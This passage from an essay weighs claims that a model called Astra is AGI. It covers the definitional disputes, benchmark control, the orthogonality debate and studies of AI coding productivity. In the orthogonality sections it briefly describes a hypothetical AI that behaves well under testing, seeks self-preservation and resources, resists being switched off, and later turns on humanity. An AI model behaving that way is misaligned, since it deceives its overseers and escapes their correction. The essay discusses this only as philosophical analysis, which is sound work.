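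The rule allows two failures, so a system could skip both the book and the screenplay, but it would then need to complete every other task, including the Nobel-quality discovery. One could argue from the public evidence that Astra passes two or three tasks. Most of the others remain untested.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus referred to these criteria in his response to Huang. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums user gleem quotes him as calling the model impressive and, by multiple reports, a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, since he had argued for years that AI needed symbolic world models and Astra builds them in some of its best work. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he had predicted that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, though AGI could. That prediction has arguably aged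 badly.

### Was AGI already here?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who defines intelligence partly by prediction, argues that AGI exists but dates it much earlier. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, because predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

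Musser objects that language is a distinct faculty in people, since some patients with brain damage lose their speech but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. The reply is reasonable, because AI need not become general the same way humans did. But it gives Huang little support, because if generality arrived with early language models, Astra is a more capable AGI and not the first one.

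Joscha Bach, another researcher from the early AGI community, denies that today's systems are general at all. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact, have read far less than a person has, and learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's standard of learning efficiency and almost the reverse of the charter's, since an employer doesn't care how much a worker read before starting. Ben Goertzel, also an AGI pioneer, has used Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, but faster, which might be enough under the charter.

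Brockman's best argument is about computer use. Until recently, developers had to write a special connector for each program an AI was to operate. An AI that works from the screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle use any software that a person can, which makes Astra's reach very general. But being able to operate a program doesn't mean Astra can complete a task in it, as its 41.4 percent score on AutomationBench illustrates.

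He could add that a gradual change has no exact starting point. Adults exist even though nobody can name the day a child becomes one. This answers the demand for a precise threshold, but it only works if Astra is well past the borderline range, and people who accept that AGI comes by degrees still disagree about that.

### The choices inside a definition

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that this disagreement involves values as well as technical questions. They call intelligence a thick concept, a philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly a way of approving of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves approval. Defining AGI also involves judging which machines are worth building.

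Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples from particular definitions. The charter's definition refers to economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. As an alternative, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, but a system could pass by misleading customers. Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder, proposed sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee, whereas DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* framework left out physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see this omission as a choice to rank mental abilities above physical ones. Other definitions differ over whether only results count or the machine must also work somewhat like a human mind. Brockman and Hendrycks disagree about memory for this reason.

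Even the word "most" requires a choice about what to count. Suppose desk work earns 60 percent of all wages in a country but takes up only 40 percent of the hours people work, including unpaid cooking, cleaning and care. A system that beats people at all desk work and at nothing else does "most" work measured by wages, but not by hours. More testing would not show which count is right. Somebody has to decide whether it matters that the wage count leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after an elderly parent at home.

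Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value choices, but want people to state them openly and want more people to help make them. They worry that if large companies alone promote a vision of AGI, whose values prevail will depend on power rather than legitimacy. The worry fits this case well because OpenAI wrote the charter, sells the product and, through Brockman, announced the new era.

### Who controls the benchmarks

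Branford and Kraft extended this kind of criticism to the tests themselves in August 2026. One of their main examples is FrontierMath, the source of one of Astra's best scores. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create it, and the two organisations did not disclose the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft also cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the company had "fudged a little bit" by using different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks.

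Their larger claim is that benchmarks can do harm even when nobody cheats. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described injustice that comes from ordinary practices, each defensible on its own. A laboratory wants the top score, journalists report the ranking, customers buy the winner, and the money pays for the next winner. People with low and unstable pay do much of the question writing and labelling. An earlier study co-written by Kraft found that several of the 20 question-answering benchmarks it examined had too many questions about men and about Western places. A model that did badly on questions about Nigeria would lose few points on such a test, so its developer would have little reason to improve it.

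The FrontierMath arrangement was bad, but it is not evidence that Astra trained on the test. The prime-number results are also evidence of Astra's mathematical ability, and leaked answers can't explain them because nobody had the answers. Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut outsiders out. ARC-AGI-3 let outsiders see how much Astra's score depended on its harness.

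Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a general reply to the argument from values, which they call "deflationary". Researchers can adopt a standard to compare systems consistently without claiming that it is the only real one. The unemployment rate, for example, depends on a decision about whether to count people who have given up looking for work. A government can still use the rate to judge whether this year is worse than last year, as long as the rule stays the same. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers rarely limit themselves to such a modest claim. *Levels of AGI* starts by offering a common language for comparing models, but then argues for including tasks that people value for more than money.

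Changing the rule can change the result. OpenAI's launch page quotes version 4.1.1 of an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2 on that version, barely above Sol's 60.9 and well below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Within a week, Artificial Analysis was reporting 53 for both Astra and Fable, with Sol six points behind. Most of the difference presumably comes from a new mix of tests. A buyer can deal with this by reading the separate results and giving most weight to the tests that resemble the work they need done.

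The reply is strongest for GDPval. OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks, and those choices reflect a view of which work matters. Artificial Analysis then adapted the same material and found that OpenAI's new flagship did worse than the model it replaced. People who choose a standard can still do badly by it, as long as others are free to run the test and publish the score. The claim that "AGI has arrived" can't be checked this way, because Huang and Brockman attached no test to it that Astra could have failed.

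## Whether greater intelligence makes a system better

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that great intelligence in a machine does not guarantee curiosity, wisdom or concern for others. Many people associate these traits with great intelligence, so they would expect good things from Astra, or a later model, if it passed every existing test of general intelligence.

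### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. One such agent is extremely intelligent and cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another cares only about making paperclips, which has become the standard example.

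Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Legg and Hutter's measure of success across many environments similarly takes the reward as given. Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality, which some philosophers use in a more demanding sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning around this preference.

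Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is logically possible, not what is easy to build. He thinks it would probably be easier to make a superintelligence that only calculates the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

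Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, argues for the thesis from a strange job offer:

1. If aliens paid people a million dollars for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a great many.
2. They would only have to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce a lot.
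3. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same questions.
4. So such an agent is possible, and it could be as good at making paperclips as people who did it for the money.

The third step is open to doubt. If an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, that failure might also limit its intelligence. Arbital accepts that this would refute the strong form of the thesis, which holds that the agent needs no special defect. The weak form claims only that such an agent is possible.

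Another argument concerns whether an agent would keep its goal as it became more intelligent:

1. An agent that considers changing its final goal judges the change by the goal it has now.
2. By that standard the change is usually bad, because an agent that stops wanting something will usually bring about less of it.
3. So an intelligent agent will usually refuse to change its final goal.

Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders. Bostrom lists some exceptions, in which an agent might change its goals to win others' trust or because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also drop a part of its goal that uses a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter.

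AIXI and a version of it that minimises reward are mathematical examples too. They make the same kind of calculation but pursue opposite goals, so intelligence can't determine the goal of every possible mind. Both need unlimited computing power, but Arbital sees no reason why only agents with good goals should have practical counterparts. Arbital's appeal to the number of possible minds is weaker. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that none has a certain goal has that many chances to be false. As Arbital admits, the same argument could be made about almost any property of a mind.

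### What a high score leaves open

If the thesis is true, a system that scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 could have good, bad or pointless goals, so we can't judge from capability alone whether its effects will be good. This also applies to systems with no goals of their own, such as WeatherNext, because the user's purpose takes the place of the system's goals.

Good behaviour during testing doesn't prove that an intelligent system has good goals. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may help people as long as this gets it more computers. If it later expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it will stop cooperating.

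Even if a highly intelligent system could have bad goals, that combination may be unlikely. A person of almost any height could in principle play professional basketball, yet most players are tall. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim that hostile minds are possible, then relying on the stronger claim that intelligence and motives are unrelated in practice. The complaint is fair, because none of the arguments above shows how often developers will produce a capable system with bad goals. If more capable systems had better goals on average, a high score would be some evidence of good goals, but establishing that would require studying the systems people actually build. Bostrom suggests looking at the designers' aims and competence, neither of which measures the system's intelligence.

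### Moral truth as a motive

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently rational mind would discover what is right and want to do it. *Superintelligence 9* (2014), a guide for an online reading group, quotes the philosopher John Danaher's version, which he calls the motivating belief objection. According to this argument, some true beliefs, which may include moral ones, necessarily motivate anyone who holds them. A more intelligent agent would presumably have more true beliefs, including ones about morality, so a superintelligence would act morally.

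David Hume thought that a belief, even about what is good, can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom says this view supports the orthogonality thesis, but argues that the thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong. An agent could have desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. It could also be excellent at planning without acquiring the relevant moral beliefs, or have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires.

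Danaher expects a committed believer in moral truth to reject the first answer, because moral beliefs might be the overriding ones. He finds the second harder to refute. He is inclined to accept some version of the objection, but thinks that, given the uncertainty and the stakes, people should act for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, breaks the optimistic view into three conditions: an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and anyone who learns it is compelled to follow it. Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave the first a 60 percent chance, and each of the others 60 percent if the earlier ones held, would give all three together only about a 22 percent chance.

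Even a superintelligence that obeyed the true morality might be terrible for people. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about what would follow if the true morality required maximising pleasure. The superintelligence would turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals.

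### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the usual argument for AI risk of changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could bring about the end of humanity.

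Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but with a different sense of "intelligence" in each. The first is about general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without questioning it. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a greatly improved Go program. A program that considers only moves on the board is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it has to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They ask why a system that can reason this broadly would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People recognise this easily, as when an adult lets a child win. It seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon to allow the first thought and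 rule out the second.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it without accepting that it is. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", the claim about promises is also false when the program wins the same number of games either way. If "better" has an objective meaning, the program might see that the claim is true and still not care, unless his three conditions hold.

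He allows that a superintelligence could change its final goal in special cases. In his example, a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to value ecosystems instead. The captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees, but will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip the captor can find if it refuses. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

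The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than paperclips alone. He later acknowledged that this argument is a little circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals are possible.

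Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, but reflection doesn't determine which goals it ends up with. Thoughtful people sometimes end up with opposite values. The risk argument can use general intelligence throughout if its second premise is only that such a mind might reflect and still have harmful goals. Müller and Cannon also grant that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

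One could also define intelligence to include having reasonable goals. A more intelligent system would then be better to some extent, but a high score on today's capability benchmarks would no longer be enough to call a system intelligent. Arbital adds that refusing to call a paperclip maximiser intelligent would not make it less powerful.

### Intelligence as the goal

The philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis but does not expect intelligent machines to be kind. He thinks the only real purposes are the shared instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. In a passage that Malcolm Pollack reproduces in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land writes: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that whatever living things now want for its own sake began as a means to something else and outgrew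 that role.

Pollack finds this history plausible but concludes instead that if nature has no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own, including the health and happiness of human societies. This is a good answer, because where a value came from doesn't settle whether to keep it. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but few people think parents who love an adopted child are making a mistake.

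*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace, defends a more careful version of Land's view. The essay grants that paperclip maximisers are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but argues that rivals that pursued intelligence directly would tend to outlast them. Unlike these rivals, a maximiser would have to keep translating "paperclip", a human-scale concept, into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist useful changes to its own motives.

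This might happen, but the essay offers no experimental evidence that the disadvantages are large enough to matter. A paperclip maximiser could also pursue intelligence as a means to its goal for as long as competition required it. lumpenspace takes more seriously the possibility that a system with a simple goal could win early and then suppress all competition. When one commenter points out that ants are enormously successful without being very clever, lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing to rule the universe. Bostrom's example of the sea squirt also suggests that intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

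Even if intelligence did win, that would not make the result good. Land tries to connect the two with a different pill for Gandhi, which would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict. Land thinks refusing it is self-defeating, because we have nothing better than intelligence for working out what is right. But Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent. And if we want intelligence because it helps us work out what is right, we are treating it as a way to find something else that has value.

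One way to test whether intelligence is valuable in itself is to imagine a universe that contains only a machine with no feelings, improving its own intelligence forever. Land's followers may call this universe good, and some philosophers count knowledge as good in itself. Anyone who thinks it would become good only if the machine enjoyed what it understood is valuing the enjoyment at least as much as the intelligence. lumpenspace concedes that a real superintelligence might not care whether humans survive, so it could be a disaster by any standard that counts human lives.

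### Goals that change with learning

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that learning changes agents' goals but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. One of her arguments is that observing an agent's choices isn't enough to separate its beliefs from its goals.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 25 percent chance of rain. She assigns a loss of 12 to getting soaked and a loss of 2 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Her expected loss is 0.25 × 12 = 3 without the umbrella and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 with it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent, and his losses are 6 and 3. His expected losses are also 3 and 1.5. Both take an umbrella, and an observer could explain either choice with the other person's beliefs and goals. Since beliefs should change as an agent learns, Taylor doubts that goals can stay completely separate and fixed. The argument is only suggestive, because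 an engineer who could read an agent's program might find its beliefs and goals stored in different places.

A more convincing argument is that new knowledge can undermine the concepts used to state an agent's goal. An agent that wants to preserve as many species as possible may learn that biologists distinguish species in several ways, which give different totals for the same forest. Its goal doesn't specify which to use, so it has to choose a more exact goal, and another agent might choose a different one.

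If Taylor is right, a system's goals may change as it becomes more capable, so developers would need to check them again. But her arguments don't imply that the changes will be improvements.

### Good of its kind and good for people

Judging a system requires a standard, even when we know exactly what the system will do. In 1956, Geach argued that things are good as members of a kind, because "good" works like "big" rather than "red". A red car is a red vehicle, but a big mouse is not a big animal. Likewise, a good burglar is not necessarily a good person. A model that is good at writing code may therefore be a bad teacher, and it may be a bad choice for a particular school.

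Geach's account works best for things with a clear function. Calling a general-purpose model "good" is vague unless we say what it is good for. The account also doesn't settle whether a function is worth performing. Geach thought it made no sense to call anything simply good. Many philosophers disagree because they think some outcomes are better than others overall. But they too need to explain what makes an outcome better.

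The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offers one standard, which is to judge social arrangements by the real freedoms they give people to live in ways they have reason to value. Sen calls these freedoms "capabilities", a different sense of the word from the capability of a machine. In one of his examples, a bicycle lets most people travel further but doesn't help someone whose disability prevents them from riding it. In another, someone fasting and someone starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

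By this standard, the value of an AI system depends on what people can do because of it. A hospital's translation system might let a patient who speaks only Tigrinya discuss her treatment. A system with a higher average score across 40 languages would not help her if Tigrinya wasn't one of them. Freedoms that people lose also matter under this standard. Bostrom notes that mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but that handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them. Under Sen's approach, both the cheaper cloth and the weavers' lost chance to make a living by weaving would count.

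Sen's approach has an advantage over asking people whether they are satisfied, because people used to having very little may say they are. Its main difficulty is deciding which freedoms count and how much. Sen leaves this largely to public discussion, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten. Two people who accept the approach could still disagree about a system that gave earlier storm warnings but tracked everyone's location. The approach is also less suited to judging effects on animals, whose suffering may matter more than their choices.

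### Capability as a multiplier

Someone could still argue that a more capable system is more valuable, because capability multiplies the good a well-directed system can do, even if it may not be good in itself. Bostrom makes a similar point about agents, saying that more intelligent ones have more mental resources for pursuing their goals. If people put most systems to worthwhile uses, making them more capable should usually make the world better. Greater capability also prevents harm from incompetence. A well-meant but inaccurate hurricane forecast can send people into the storm's path, and an assistant that misunderstands its instructions can do damage even if its purpose is good.

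The argument is strong, but it depends on how bad the bad uses are. Suppose that 90 percent of a system's uses are good and each adds an amount of value equal to its capability, *c*. The other 10 percent are harmful, and each does *k* times as much harm as a good use does good. The average value per use is

0.9*c* − 0.1*kc* = (0.9 − 0.1*k*)*c*

If *k* is 1, the average is 0.8*c*, and doubling the system's capability doubles its benefit. The average falls to zero when *k* is 9. When *k* is 12, it is −0.3*c*, and doubling the capability doubles the loss. The value of *k* is probably low for weather forecasts, but it could be far higher for a system that helps researchers develop vaccines and could also help someone make a biological weapon.

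In real systems, capability and direction don't multiply this neatly. An extra day of hurricane warning gives a family time to evacuate if they have a car and somewhere to go, but a neighbour with neither may gain nothing until someone sends a bus. The direction can also change as capability grows, as with the agent that stops cooperating once it no longer needs people.

Defenders of the multiplier argument have to concede that a benchmark score measures, at best, the size of the multiplier, not whether it multiplies good or harm. To call a system "well-directed", they also have to examine its purpose, its constraints and whether people can contest its decisions. Their critics should concede that a forecaster with an admirable purpose but no skill saves nobody. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both positions. Arbital points out that it supports the hope that people can build a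 very capable AI with good goals, as well as the warning that they can fail.

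## Programmers using AI, and what the extra code achieved

Software development is a good place to see how much of an AI system's capability turns into benefit, because programmers' tools record every stage of the work. A programmer saves changes to a project in small batches called commits. When the changes are ready, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. Colleagues or automated tools review the proposal, and someone merges it if it is good enough. From time to time the team publishes a release, a numbered version for people to use. If a change causes trouble, a programmer can undo it with another pull request, called a revert.

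### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

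AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12 percent came when a developer first adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use. The gain that built up with use is less certain, because productive developers may use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at 14 and 18 percent, but neither is clearly different from zero by the usual statistical standard.

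The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes and new features also increased faster than pull requests as a whole.

A merged pull request is evidence that somebody changed the code and that the change passed whatever check the company applied, but it is a poor measure of what the change was worth. One pull request may correct a spelling mistake in a menu, while another lets customers pay in a new currency. More bug fixes could even be a bad sign if AI wrote the bugs. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They write that their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

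Reverts made up no larger a share of pull requests than before, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a revert usually means that someone noticed a problem and found it easier to remove the change than to repair it, so reverts would not reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other merges. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

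Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, which is still much less than a programmer's salary. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no cap on tool budgets and a lot of new code. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain in output was only 12 percent and could have been zero.

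### Randomised trials

The company's developers chose when to start using AI, and they may have changed how they worked at the same time. Randomised trials avoid this problem. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers and found that an early tool that suggested code as developers typed raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26 percent.

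The evaluation group METR got a very different result in early 2025. According to eWeek's *Surprise*, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is a reason to be careful with surveys.

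METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. These estimates are probably too low, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

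### From lines of code to app stores

Finishing a task sooner doesn't mean that anyone uses the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked what happened beyond that point, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-users from the same year were probably using AI privately. They then compared how each pair's output changed from the 11 weeks before adoption to weeks 21 to 30 after it.

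The table gives the estimated increases in percent. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. A supervised agent writes and edits code while the programmer watches, and an independent agent takes on a whole task and submits a pull request.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
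| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not estimated |

Adding up each row gives the figures that Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a rise of as much as 180 percent in coding activity, measured in commits, and 30 percent in releases. The comparison is a little unfair because only the 180 percent includes independent agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 140 percent, still much larger than the 30 percent rise in releases.

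The estimate for releases is also less reliable than the others. It covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, so it leaves out anyone AI helped to publish for the first time. It varies a lot between tools, from 29 percent for Claude Code to about zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's supervised agent.

People often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that involves no AI. People who adopted Docker made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Even if none of that increase was due to Docker, a similar bias would explain only a small part of the 109 percent increase for supervised agents. It could explain more of the 36 percent increase for autocomplete, but the gain in the randomised trials was roughly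 that size too.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and were adding about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Yet the total use of each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months did not rise in either store or in Google's Play Store, as measured by downloads for Google and Chrome and by the number of ratings for Apple. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. This part of the study has no comparison group, so demand for new apps might have been falling for some other reason.

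### Why the gains shrink

Review is the most obvious bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

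Demirer and colleagues describe such bottlenecks with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of *g* and human effort stays the same, their best-fitting version implies that the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75*g*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 43 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises that output by 59 percent, and larger increases add no noticeable improvement. The model fits the autocomplete figures fairly well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match those figures, and they call it highly stylized. A shortage of reviewers would also look the same in the model as a shortage of people to test the product or decide what to build. Records of finished changes waiting in a queue would help confirm that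 review is the problem. A better test would be to give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and see whether those teams published more releases than the rest.

Programmers may also be using AI to do work of little value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. These figures are guesses, and METR's own staff gave lower ones than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the 2025 trial had been.

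Gains in speed and value can differ even if everyone answers accurately. Suppose a researcher used to spend a day on an analysis and can now do it in half a day. She spends the other half on an interactive dashboard that would have taken her four days by hand. AI has made her twice as fast at her old work and five times as fast at her new work, since the analysis and dashboard together would have taken five days. METR (2026) argues that the gain in value lies between two such figures. She could have done a second analysis instead of the dashboard, so she presumably thinks the dashboard is worth at least as much. But before AI she never thought a dashboard was worth four days, so counting it as four days' work exaggerates its value. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* gives the example of personal apps that would not have been worth the effort before AI.

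An issue tracker could help test this explanation, because teams usually rank tasks before starting them. If the extra pull requests came mostly from the lowest-ranked tasks and few customers opened the new features, low demand would explain much of the gap.

Delay is harder to judge because Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data on apps from the period when programmers could use agents, and a good app may need several versions before it catches on. But they gave older apps only three months to find users too, so delay can explain the flat usage only if new apps now take longer to find an audience than they used to, perhaps because so many more are competing for attention. Tracking each month's new apps for two or three years would settle this. The benefit was delayed if usage of the 2025 apps eventually overtook that of the 2023 apps at the same age, whereas a lasting gap would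 point to some other problem with the apps or the market.

Downloads also miss some benefits. A company's internal software never appears in an app store. An update that stops an existing app from crashing may help millions of people, but Demirer and colleagues count only the use of new apps. Someone who switches to an app that suits her better may benefit a lot without using her phone more. Demirer and colleagues argue against this last possibility because more of the new apps have almost no users. That is reasonable for the typical new app, though an app with eight users can still matter a great deal to them. To find such benefits, researchers would need records of crashes, of time saved by employees who use in-house tools, and of what people would pay to keep the software they have.

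### Which purpose to measure

The tools worked for an executive who wanted more merged pull requests. They may have made things worse for someone hoping to find an audience for a new app, since about twice as many new apps on Apple's store now share no more use than before. A system is useful only for some purpose, and these results concern different purposes, so they shouldn't be averaged. Defining AGI by economically valuable work also requires choosing what to count. The app-store figures are a reason to ask for evidence from the end of the process, such as how much people use the finished apps, before claiming a benefit there, but they are not a reason to doubt that AI can write code.

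Sometimes that evidence is favourable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use probably caused most of the acceleration. If the employees' guesses were right, most of their extra speed did not reach the final product, but the company still improved its models much faster. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

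Defenders of the tools can reply that organisations need time to adapt. He and colleagues compare the present with the 1970s to 1990s, when computers brought benefits only after firms had reorganised work around them and staff had learned new skills. Demirer and colleagues think the gap may narrow as AI takes over later stages of the work, and their figures support this. Autocomplete raised pull requests by 11 percent, while each kind of agent raised them by at least 65 percent. All the adopters they studied had started by the end of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In Eastwood's article, Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and put more effort into merging, releasing and maintaining software.

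The reply is plausible, and researchers can test it by checking whether firms that reorganise publish more software that people use than firms that only buy the tools. But adapting can also mean accepting less scrutiny. The company with the doubling target kept up with the extra code largely by sending fewer changes to human reviewers, and it may take years to find out which problems those reviewers would have caught.

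## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the people it would have scored

Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was a machine-learning model that the city of Amsterdam built to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019 and dropped it in late 2023, after a pilot with real applicants. Someone in Amsterdam who needs welfare can only apply to the city, whereas a programmer who dislikes an AI tool may be able to avoid it or change employers.

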